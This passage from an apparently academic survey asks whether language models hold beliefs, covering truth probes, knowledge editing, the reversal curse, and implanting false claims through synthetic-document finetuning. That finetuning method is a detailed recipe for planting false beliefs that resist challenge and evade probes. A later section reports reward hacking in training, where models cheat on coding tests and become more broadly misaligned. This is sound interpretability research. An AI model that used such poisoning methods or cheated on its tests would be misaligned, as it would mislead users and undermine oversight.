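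The researcher then shuffled the labels within each family 1,999 times and retrained the probe at the best layer each time. No shuffled version did as well as the real one, which gives a p-value of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. Because the researcher had picked the best of 35 places, he or she multiplied this by 35 to get 0.0175, the same correction the salmon study needed. Another probe, trained to predict whether the model itself would call a statement coherent, scored 0.92 at layer 17. But the model had called only 12 of the 85 statements coherent, and the score ranged from 0.75 to 1.00 depending on which statements were held out.

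The shuffled-label control shows how well a probe could do by luck, and the random-weight control shows how much of its success comes from the input and the architecture. Neither shows that the model uses the information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which even the cause of a behaviour is ambiguous. Two components, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Keeping only A or only B reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. To learn that the network uses both, one has to set each to 1 in turn while the input is 0 and see that the output changes both times.

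Truth directions may well be redundant in this way. Ying and colleagues found a direction that distinguished true from false statements on all their datasets, removed it from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this several times, and the first five directions, all at right angles to one another, each worked in every domain. Removing one of these directions might leave the model's answers unchanged because later layers can use another. A probe that succeeds along one of them does not show which direction, if any, the model uses.

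### Does the model use the direction?

Ying and colleagues steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the difference between their log probabilities. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

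These effects are small. An increase of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer against the wrong one by e^0.05, or about 1.05, and a decrease of 0.07 multiplies them by about 0.93. The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. The general direction may have done badly because its training data included sycophancy as well as facts. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more.

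The direction that best meets the uniformity condition did not help the model choose true answers, and the directions that did help were narrow. If no single direction is both general and useful in this way, the model may lack a single representation of truth and instead have many representations that each play part of the role of a belief.

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed conditions and reached a more favourable conclusion. They probed both the residual stream and the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate across the models. Training the probes on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across domains, as uniformity requires.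 Single heads gave the most encouraging results. Mendozza and Søgaard argue that these findings support attributing beliefs to models on some standard accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do.

The two steering results are compatible because a direction can reliably change a model's behaviour without making its answers more accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires the specific change that a believer would make. The result on uniformity also needs careful interpretation, because probes trained on varied data can produce a general direction by adding up specific ones. Moderate coherence is the most direct evidence against a full set of beliefs.

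Retraction is a better test of whether a model uses what it represents, because a believer should withdraw an answer it comes to think is wrong. Researchers have read from models' activations, while the models were still writing, whether they represented their own answers as correct. The models withdrew answers only when the reading was on the "incorrect" side. Steering the activations towards that side made the models more likely to go on and check the answer, and changed their attention patterns. Further training made the models better at retracting by making these internal readings more accurate.

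The probe readings often disagreed with the same model's answers to simple factual questions. A model could therefore have the right answer available from its weights, write a wrong one, and represent the wrong one as correct at that moment. People's occurrent beliefs can also conflict with their standing ones. A probe reading taken during one answer is evidence about an occurrent belief, but it can be a poor predictor of the model's answer to another question.

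## Replacing a fact and testing whether the model believes it

A false fact that researchers implant in a model is easier to study than a fact the model learned in ordinary training. When a model places Paris in France, nobody can say which training texts produced the answer, and those texts probably also contained most of the conclusions a tester might ask about. When researchers implant a false fact, they know how it got into the model, can compare the model with an unaltered copy, and can look for conclusions that follow from the false claim but don't appear in ordinary text. If a model has been taught only that Paris is in Italy and then answers that Parisians used to pay in lire, it must have combined the new claim with something it already represented.

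### Ripple effects

Early tests of knowledge editing checked whether the model repeated the new fact in other wordings and left unrelated facts alone. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, argued that tests should also check whether the model updates facts that follow from the new one. For example, a model edited to place Rome in France should also place the Colosseum in France and change its answer about the language spoken in Rome. They called these changes ripple effects and built a benchmark of 5,000 edits to test for them.

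One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then also identify Prince as that person's sibling, and the edit should hold when a question uses Prince's full name. The model should give the professions of Prince's siblings and name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Prince's mother and other siblings should stay the same.

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the chosen fact but did poorly on most of the other requirements. Larger models handled ripple effects better, and edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, scored best. So the models could draw some of these conclusions, but the weight edits did not make use of that ability. A prompt does not remove the difficulty entirely, though. *Benchmarking Safety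 Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that both kinds of editing changed the fact itself but did much worse on questions that needed several steps.

*Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports that after edits with ROME, the rank-one method described earlier, GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions correctly but only 12.5% of questions that required several steps. It calls the inserted facts "orphaned facts", which the model can recall but not reason with.

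Part of the reason may be the order of the layers. To name the old currency of the country Paris is in, a model has to first find the country and then its currency. If an edit makes "Italy" available only in a late layer, the layers that could have turned "Italy" into "lira" have already run. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, call this "hopping too late". They also found that edited models sometimes gave the edited fact as the answer whatever the question, which here would mean answering "Italy" when asked for a currency. Repeating the edit in more than one layer raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, roughly doubling it, but made the models somewhat less fluent and less accurate on other facts.

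*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports further gains on chains of up to four steps. But its method also receives the other facts that have to change along each chain, so the gains don't show that editing one fact is enough to change the others.

### Which other beliefs should change?

Testing for ripple effects requires knowing the correct answers, which are often unclear. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the new fact doesn't settle which. Similarly, supposing that the Moon is made of cheese leaves open what the Apollo astronauts brought back.

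An edit also changes a fact without giving the model a source or context. A person who reads that the Space Needle is in London can ask whether someone moved it, whether London has a tower of the same name, or whether the writer made a mistake. The right conclusion depends on what the reader already believes, and the tests that Hase and colleagues reviewed did not check a model's background beliefs. If a model imitates many authors and has no single view of its own, it is unclear whose belief the edit is meant to change.

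To get a test with definite answers, Hase and colleagues trained a language model with 83 million parameters from scratch on text about a made-up world. The text contained 100,000 facts, some of which depended on others. For example, where someone studied made certain occupations more likely. The team also fitted a Bayesian model to the same text, which let them calculate how each probability should change given new evidence, and they used its answers as the correct ones.

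The Bayesian model works by counting. Suppose there are only two schools, one for architecture and one for drama, and the text says eight times that Arthur Green went to the architecture school. Each count starts at 1, so the probabilities are 9/10 for architecture and 1/10 for drama. If 80% of people from the architecture school become architects, and 10% of those from the drama school, the probability that Green is an architect is

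0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

An edit then changes Green's school to the drama school, and the Bayesian model treats this as 1,000 new observations. The probability of the drama school rises to 1,001/1,010, or about 0.99, and the probability that Green is an architect falls to about 0.11.

The edited language model gave the new answer to the edited question every time. But when the Bayesian model also changed its answer about a dependent fact, such as the person's occupation, the language model gave the right new answer only 1% of the time. It also did not learn that the edited sentence followed by "is true" had become more likely. The language model broke the rules of probability before the edits too, so the editing method is not the only cause of these failures. A model this small may also have memorised everyone's occupation without learning that schools predict occupations, in which case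 no edit to the school could have had the right effect. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacked some basic logical abilities of larger models.

A model that changes Green's school but keeps the occupation might have beliefs and revise them badly, or it might have no beliefs to revise. In Hofweber and colleagues' terms, the model would be irrational in the first case, like a person with contradictory beliefs, and arational in the second, like a toaster, to which the standards of rationality do not apply.

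### Belief depth

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough attempt to implant beliefs and test them, in *Believe It or Not*. They measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. They tested whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), keeps it under scrutiny and challenge (robustness), and represents it internally as it represents true statements. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The claims fell into four grades of plausibility.

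| Grade | Claims | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obviously false | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F |
| Subtly false | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| False, about events before the model's training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022 |
| False, about events after the training data ended | 5 | An uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 |

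For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. The description settles some of the questions that changing the fact alone leaves open, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

They compared three ways of implanting the claims. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts per claim and used the one that worked best. AlphaEdit, which builds on ROME, changes an MLP matrix so that a subject leads to a new object, without changing the layer's output for a large sample of ordinary text. In the earlier example of Paris and Lyon, the edit would read along a direction at right angles to Lyon's key.

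The remaining method, synthetic document finetuning, continues the model's training on generated documents that all take the claim for granted. A language model proposes types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, generates ideas for each type, then writes and revises the documents. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 of these documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. Without the web documents, the finetuned models tended to bring up the implanted claim in unrelated conversations.

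**Generality.** The usual oven temperature for a cake is about 350°F. To test whether the model would use the false claim of 450°F in other contexts, the researchers asked it to write code for a smart oven and to make a web page with a recipe. They asked about temperature safety in commercial bakery kitchens without mentioning the claim. They also asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how long ovens last, and therefore on how hot they run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better. The researchers left out ambiguous answers, so the scores cover only answers that fitted one claim better than the other.

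Across the 24 claims, both prompts and documents led the model to apply the falsehoods in all three kinds of task, although it applied the obvious ones less reliably in practical tasks such as writing code. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest.

Prompted models and document-trained models behaved very differently when the false claim was challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. A prompted model that had been repeating the false result of the Kansas amendment vote now correctly reported that the amendment had failed, while a document-trained model still reported that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In another test, a second language model argued against the claim for four turns. Document-trained models mostly kept their position and often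 argued back, using details from the generated documents.

Obvious falsehoods were more fragile. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text. This is one of the in-between cases that dispositionalists describe.

Longer reasoning did little to weaken implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted six in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and allowed it up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but its final answer was still 450°F. The researchers suspect that current training does little to make models question what they have already learned. If so, part of this robustness reflects a lack of scrutiny rather than deep belief.

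Two further tests help distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it. The first put the model in situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm. A model instructed to pretend that a claim was true gave it up much more often than a document-trained model did, at least for subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff. Since acceptance shifts with the stakes and belief does not, this result suggests that the document-trained model believed those two kinds of claim.

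In the other test, a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, and the document-trained models often abandoned the implanted claim. Beliefs should respond to evidence this way. However, the original model also gave up true claims when the search returned the false account, so the test mostly shows that models trust search results.

**Plausibility.** The best predictor of success was the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question. On most measures, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation in success between claims. The model's own ratings of how plausible the claims were predicted success less well. Belief in the more plausible claims typically appeared with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, while for obvious falsehoods, adding more documents continued to help.

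Slocum and colleagues made many of the claims about events after the cutoff by denying surprising real events, so the original model often already favoured the false version. High scores for these claims are therefore weak evidence that the method is powerful.

### Do implanted claims look true from the inside?

The researchers then trained a standard truth probe on 200 statements that categorized something correctly or incorrectly, such as calling an airline a company or a plant. They applied the probe to both answers to two-choice questions about each implanted claim. They counted an implant as successful if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false. Document training met this standard for most claims, but not for the most obvious falsehoods.

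Prompting mostly met this criterion too, but prompted models often dropped the same claims under pressure. A standard probe therefore can't distinguish a claim that a model will defend from one that it will give up as soon as someone questions it. These readings, like other probe readings, are evidence about occurrent belief more than about standing belief.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a harder test with what they call adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. Unlike standard probes, which are trained only on ordinary facts, these were also trained on implanted falsehoods. The researchers included the implanted true claims to stop the probe from succeeding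 just by detecting which topics had appeared in generated documents.

These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues conclude that no linear probe could distinguish the missed claims from genuine knowledge. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a probe trained on more topics might find a direction that these missed. For events after the cutoff, the model also had no record of what really happened, so it had little information that contradicted the false version.

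A probe's ability to separate most implanted claims from true ones does not prove that the model disbelieves the implanted ones. Someone who learned the capital of Burkina Faso last week and the capital of France in childhood believes both, even if a good enough brain scan could tell the two memories apart. The probe may also have been detecting claims that the generated documents presented as surprising. Those documents contained far more words for surprise than ordinary web text does, and when Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into features, they found some that responded to false claims and some that responded to what is normal or conventional.

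Another group of features responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as what would happen if someone threw a baseball at nearly the speed of light. This group is harder to explain away. If a model represents an implanted claim partly as it represents a "what if" question, its attitude toward the claim may be closer to imagining than to believing.

Researchers who implant a claim in a model know where it came from, but they still have to test whether the model believes it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about synthetic documents. The methods are the same as for any other belief, and role play can make their results misleading in the same way.

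### Why documents may succeed where an edit fails

A textbook, a recipe and an oven manual each lead up to the temperature of 450°F with different words, so training on them has to adjust the weights that the model uses in each context. The model may then be able to recall the claim in many ways, and in early enough layers for later steps to use it. AlphaEdit instead changes the output for a few specific keys, so a question that brings up the subject through different keys may not trigger the edit.

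Slocum and colleagues tested part of this explanation by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and varying the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. More variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved performance on tests of wider use. They also gave AlphaEdit many more rewordings of each claim, which brought no consistent improvement, so a lack of data does not explain its failure. Training on documents can also work without a large change to the weights. When the changes were restricted to rank one, the method did much worse at first but worked well again after ten passes through the documents.

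The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which suits short facts with a clear subject and object. The researchers had to cut each story into single sentences to use it. Sentences with too little context didn't connect with one another, while longer ones produced an unclear key. Some of AlphaEdit's failure may come from this mismatch rather than from editing itself.

None of these experiments traced how a document-trained model recalls its claim, so the idea of many paths remains an inference. The gains He and colleagues got by repeating an edit in more than one layer support it indirectly. A simpler possibility is that the model is repeating a consequence it read instead of working it out, since 40,000 documents about very hot ovens might well include some on bakery safety. Researchers could test this by removing every mention of one consequence from the documents and then asking the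 model about it.

Some results don't look like rational persuasion. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief only in the obvious falsehoods, although the model recognised the documents as false when asked about them. Changing the credibility of the people and institutions in the documents also made little difference. Training the model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that the claim was true did prevent belief.

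A careful reader would discount a document labeled as false. Hase and colleagues had doubted that more next-word prediction training would engage any ability a model might have to revise its beliefs, because pretraining never teaches it to revise them. The results with the notices fit that doubt. Training on documents can produce states that resemble beliefs in many ways, but the model does not seem to acquire them by weighing evidence.

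### Larger models and later experiments

The method also seems to work on stronger models. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with one billion to 72 billion parameters, and the method worked at least as well on the larger models as on the smaller ones. They got their strongest results with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they trained on generated conversations because OpenAI did not offer training on plain documents.

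Sutradhar and Roger (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, 2026) tried to avoid training a new model for each claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document's fact stated before it in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false facts in the same place. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. On causal questions and rough estimates, the model came close to models trained on documents about a single fact, except for events after the knowledge cutoff. But it abandoned the false fact more often than those models did when a user pushed back.

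They also used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into words, to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words appeared when the original model processed a false fact. In models trained on documents about one false fact, they appeared for other falsehoods but not for that one. In the new model, they hardly appeared for any fact in the marked part of the prompt. The training also lowered the readings for false statements elsewhere in the prompt, so it may have weakened the model's signal for falsehood more generally.

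This model's beliefs, if it has any, last only as long as the prompt that supplies them. Its weights make it generally ready to treat marked claims as known, which is a capacity to form occurrent beliefs rather than a standing belief in any one claim. The models trained on a single fact are better candidates for having a standing belief, but they also became worse at telling real things from invented ones, which this model could mostly still do.

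A standing belief should also influence what a believer learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program stop before its tests run. Models that learn to cheat can start to misbehave in other settings as well. Telling the model in the prompt during training that the cheating is acceptable can prevent this wider misbehavior, presumably because cheating with permission is not a sign of bad character.

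Jose and Stastny tested whether a belief in the weights could have the same effect as the prompt. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, and passed tests adapted from those for belief depth. But when further training taught it to cheat on coding problems, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The prompt still worked as expected on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents, so the idea guided learning only when it was in the prompt.

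In another case, documents did steer later learning. Jose and Stastny generated about 19,000 documents stating that reward hackers prefer to judge actions by their consequences, a link that the original model did not make. After the model trained on these documents learned to cheat, it appealed to consequences much more often when answering ethical questions. They conclude that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one. However, they tested only one model and one set of coding problems, and approval of cheating is much vaguer than an oven temperature. A belief about baking at 450°F might carry over into later training more reliably.

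## Training small models to see how knowledge becomes organised

The models in the implanting experiments had already been trained on much of the internet, so it is hard to tell why varied documents worked better than direct edits. Researchers who train a small model from scratch choose all of its training text. They can give two models the same facts in differently written texts, then compare what each model can do with those facts and where it encodes them.

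### Facts a model can recite but not retrieve

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. In the simplest version, each person had one six-sentence biography, which always gave the details in that order. The first sentence used the person's name, and the others used only pronouns.

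They trained a model with 124 million parameters on these biographies for 540 passes, until it predicted the start of each detail with over 99% accuracy. They then finetuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same kind of question about the other half. The model had been trained on the biographies of the people in the test, but not on questions about them.

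It answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It did best on birth dates (33%), which came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed. Changing the biographies made far more difference.

| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording but shuffled sentences | 70% |
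| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained nearly linear probes on the model's last-layer activations just before each detail in a biography. With one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right almost 100% of the time at the word immediately before the employer, but only about 2% of the time at earlier positions. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, it was right almost every time from the first position, before any details had appeared. They also trained probes on the activations for the name alone, and the accuracy of these probes closely matched the model's accuracy on the questions.

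When the details come in a fixed order, the employer always follows the same birth date, city, university and subject, so the model can learn to predict the employer from that list. In a key-value memory, the list would then be the key, and a question that mentions only Anya's name lacks that key, so the model can't find her employer. When the details are shuffled, any of the others may come after the employer, so the model can't rely on the list. Only the name always comes first, so it becomes the key.

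Both models could recite that Anya worked for Meta, so in some sense both stored the fact in their weights. But a dispositionalist would have reason to say that only the second had a standing belief that she did. The result could also help explain why varied documents implant a claim more deeply than documents that resemble each other.

The model did better in two other experiments. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions in with the biographies from the start, one biography per person was enough for 86.6% accuracy. The model learned some people's details from the questions first, and only later connected them with the biographies. In the other experiment, they added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and finetuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original group, whose biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding ordinary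 text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to connect details with names, and then to have done the same for people who had only one biography. Real training text describes many people in many ways, so large models probably do better than the simplest experiment suggests.

### Facts learned in one direction

Even the best of these models could recall what they had learned about a person only when given the name. A companion paper by Allen-Zhu and Li, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), gave models all six details about a person and asked for the first name. Accuracy was near zero, although the models had trained on such questions about other people. They succeeded only when the pretraining text put some of the details before the name.

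Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They finetuned GPT-3 on invented facts, with 30 paraphrases of each. When the facts put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model produced the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the facts put the name first, it produced the right description from the name 50.0% of the time and the right name from the description 0.0% of the time. Given one of these descriptions, the model rated the correct name no more probable than a random one, so there was no sign of even a weak association in that direction.

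Paraphrases had helped with the biographies, but the ones used here could not, because they all kept the original order. Berglund and colleagues also trained the model on other facts in both orders, hoping it would learn the general pattern, but this made no difference.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked about the parents it had named, it could identify the child only 33% of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text gave parent and child in each order. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing details about private individuals, but models without such training showed the same gap.

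Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, but they lack a way to apply this ability to facts stored in their weights. People also recall some things, such as the alphabet, better in one direction, but someone who has just learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" can normally say who composed it.

Next-token training may explain the reversal curse. When a sentence starts with "Uriah Hawthorne", the model adjusts its weights to predict the title from the name, but never the name from the title. Several remedies add the missing prediction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on every text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a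 reversal task on which Llama scored 0%.

(Not every sentence should be reversible. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of "A is B" does not always give a valid statement. "Paris is a city" does not imply that any city is Paris.)

A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions doesn't necessarily have one representation of it. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared three kinds of training. Ordinary next-token training scored near zero on reversals, even though many other facts in the training data appeared in both directions. BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, reached 86.4% on invented celebrities. The four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 reached 45.0% when it trained on sentences with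 words blanked out, each followed by the complete sentence. Both methods scored 0% when the training never blanked out the entity that answers the reverse question.

They then compared the models' activations just before the answer in each direction. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear probe also could not reliably tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. In Gemma, these included unrelated facts, and in BERT they were mainly facts about the same entity. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that both models probably store two entries for each fact. But the model is about to give a different answer in each direction, so we should expect some distance even if both answers come from a common store. A linear test could also miss a more complicated connection.

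Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, got a model to answer reverse questions without training it on any reversed facts. They added training statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about who is married to whom. A pretrained model with one billion parameters then answered 50% of the reverse questions correctly, up from almost none.

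They prove that this can work in a one-layer transformer, and a simplified case with one couple shows why. The table gives the scores for each possible answer after the model reads each name.

| | Reads "Alice" | Reads "Bob" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers "Alice" | 0 | x |
| Answers "Bob" | 1 | 0 |

Suppose that training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the score in the lower left to 1. The question "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on x, which no training sentence mentions. Of all the tables that fit the training data, gradient descent favours one with a small nuclear norm, which is the smallest total size of rank-one pieces that add up to the table. For a table with two rows and two columns, the square of this norm equals the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. Here that is

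1 + x² + 2|x| = (1 + |x|)²

which is smallest when x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse question. The identity statements replace the two zeros with 1, and the square of the norm becomes

3 + x² + 2|1 − x|

This is 5 when x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 when x = 1. All four scores are then equal, so a single rank-one piece can produce the whole table. The reverse fact appears because storing it makes the table simpler.

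Alice and Bob now have equal scores as answers about Bob, so the choice between them depends on the word "wife". The proof assumes that the model represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which real models do only roughly, if at all. Still, the result suggests that the reversal curse comes largely from which solution training favours, and that a transformer can store the reverse fact without being trained on it.

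### Combining facts

In their companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether models can use a fact they can already recall. They took models that could state almost everyone's birth month and asked whether each person was born in an even month. The task only requires sorting twelve months into two groups, yet after finetuning on 10,000 people, the model was right 75.9% of the time (guessing would give 50%). It needed 50,000 people to reach 95.3%.

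In a harder task, each of 100 degree subjects had a "luckiness" score, and the model had to identify which of two people had studied the luckier subject. Training on 50,000 people gave 53.9% accuracy, hardly better than chance, and even 2.5 million training examples barely helped. Accuracy rose to 99.6% if the model first wrote down the two subjects. Training with these written steps didn't improve its accuracy when it had to answer without them.

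When a model writes a fact down, the fact becomes part of its input, so every layer can use it to compute the next token. Otherwise, the model has to retrieve the fact and use it in a single pass through its layers. Modern reasoning models usually write out intermediate steps, so they can avoid this without any change in how their weights store facts.

In 2024, Boshi Wang and colleagues investigated why transformers sometimes fail to combine two facts in a single forward pass. They trained transformers from scratch on made-up facts of the form "Mara's boss is Tom" and "Tom's birthplace is Lyon", and on some questions that require two facts, such as where Mara's boss was born. Every fact appeared individually in the training data, but the researchers kept some facts out of the two-step training questions.

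The models soon memorised the training data. After much more training, they began to answer new two-step questions correctly, a delayed kind of learning known as grokking. But they succeeded only with facts that had already appeared in other two-step questions. They kept failing with the remaining facts, although they could state each one separately.

The team traced the computation and found that the lower layers went from Mara to Tom and the upper layers from Tom to Lyon. Tom's birthplace therefore has to be available in the upper layers. Two-step questions in training force the model to store it there. A fact that appears only on its own can stay in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the model identifies Tom as Mara's boss. Edited facts can fail in follow-up questions for a similar reason.

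By contrast, the models could correctly compare ages, such as whether Mara is older than Tom, even using facts that had never appeared in a comparison. The lower layers can look up both ages at the same time and the upper layers only have to compare them, so the model needs to store each fact only once.

This seems to conflict with the near-chance results on luckiness. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues trained on facts and comparisons together from the start, and for much longer, while Allen-Zhu and Li added comparisons only after pretraining had shaped the weights. A model's ability to use its knowledge may therefore depend on what else it was learning when it acquired that knowledge.

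Storing a fact twice is clumsy, and other researchers have found ways to avoid it. Wang and colleagues improved composition by making different layers share weights. Ma and colleagues trace identity statements to 2025 work by Lin and others, who used them to get two-step answers from models trained only on single facts. Identity statements thus help with both reversal and composition, even though they are uninformative.

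In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and others compared how models use facts learned by finetuning with how they use the same facts in a prompt. The models usually drew conclusions more flexibly from the prompt, although finetuning allowed some reversals (inferring "B is A" from "A is B") when the facts belonged to a larger structure of related knowledge. Finetuning worked better when the model was also trained on conclusions it had drawn from the documents in its prompt. Coda-Forno and colleagues call the difficulty of using knowledge in the weights the "latent generalization" problem.

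This supports the view that models reason better with occurrent beliefs than with standing ones. It also suggests that a model's failure to draw a conclusion from its weights is weak evidence that it can't draw that conclusion at all, since it may be able to after recalling the fact in writing.

### How a truth direction could form

Next-token training doesn't label sentences as true or false, so it isn't obvious why a model's activations should separate the two. Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2025, which Lampinen and colleagues summarise in their study of changing representations. True statements tend to appear together, as do false ones. An encyclopedia that gives the correct location for Paris will probably do the same for Berlin, while an unreliable website may get both wrong. A model can therefore predict the next statement better if it keeps track of whether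 the previous ones were true.

A small calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose 80% of documents are always right about where cities are. The other 20% are always wrong, and choose equally among ten wrong countries. A document has already said where Paris is, and the next words are "Berlin is in". A model that ignores the sentence about Paris should give "Germany" a probability of 0.8 and each wrong country 0.02. Its average loss is

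0.8 × (−ln 0.8) + 0.2 × (−ln 0.02) ≈ 0.96

A model that noticed whether the document was right about Paris can tell which kind of document it is reading. It gives "Germany" a probability of 1 in a reliable document, and each of the ten wrong countries 0.1 in an unreliable one. Its average loss is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−ln 0.1) ≈ 0.46

So tracking truth cuts the loss by about half, even though the training rewards only prediction.

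Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on synthetic text with this property. The model first memorised individual facts. Later it developed a direction that separated true statements from false ones, and its loss then fell further. They also found related patterns in pretrained language models. The order makes sense, because a model can't detect that a document is wrong about Paris until it has learned where Paris is.

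This is a concrete reason why a system trained only to predict text would represent truth. But the property that helps prediction is whether a statement belongs with the others in reliable documents, so a direction formed this way would track truth only as well as reliable writers do.

Such a signal might also respond to what the surrounding text makes likely. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction to separate factual from non-factual answers to plain questions. They then told Gemma 3 that it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. On new science questions, wrong answers scored higher along that direction than right ones. A direction for ethical judgements also flipped. The researchers suspected that the first direction tracked which answer was appropriate, so they fitted a new one that stayed stable on opposite day, but this new direction flipped during role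 play. Nobody has shown that these directions formed in the way Ravfogel and colleagues describe, but a signal that exists to predict the next statement could well behave like this.

### One picture, two networks

If truth directions form because of how statements cluster in text, a model could form separate ones for subjects that rarely appear together. Knowledge would be similarly divided if a model stored a fact and its reverse separately, or kept copies of a fact in different layers. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that such divisions are common. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to split one concept into several disconnected pieces (fracture) and mix those pieces with unrelated ones (entanglement). Ideally, the network would instead have a unified factored representation,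 which represents each concept once and keeps different concepts apart.

Their main example is a small network that draws a skull. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each neuron also has a value at every pixel, so researchers can display each neuron's values as a picture and see everything the network computes.

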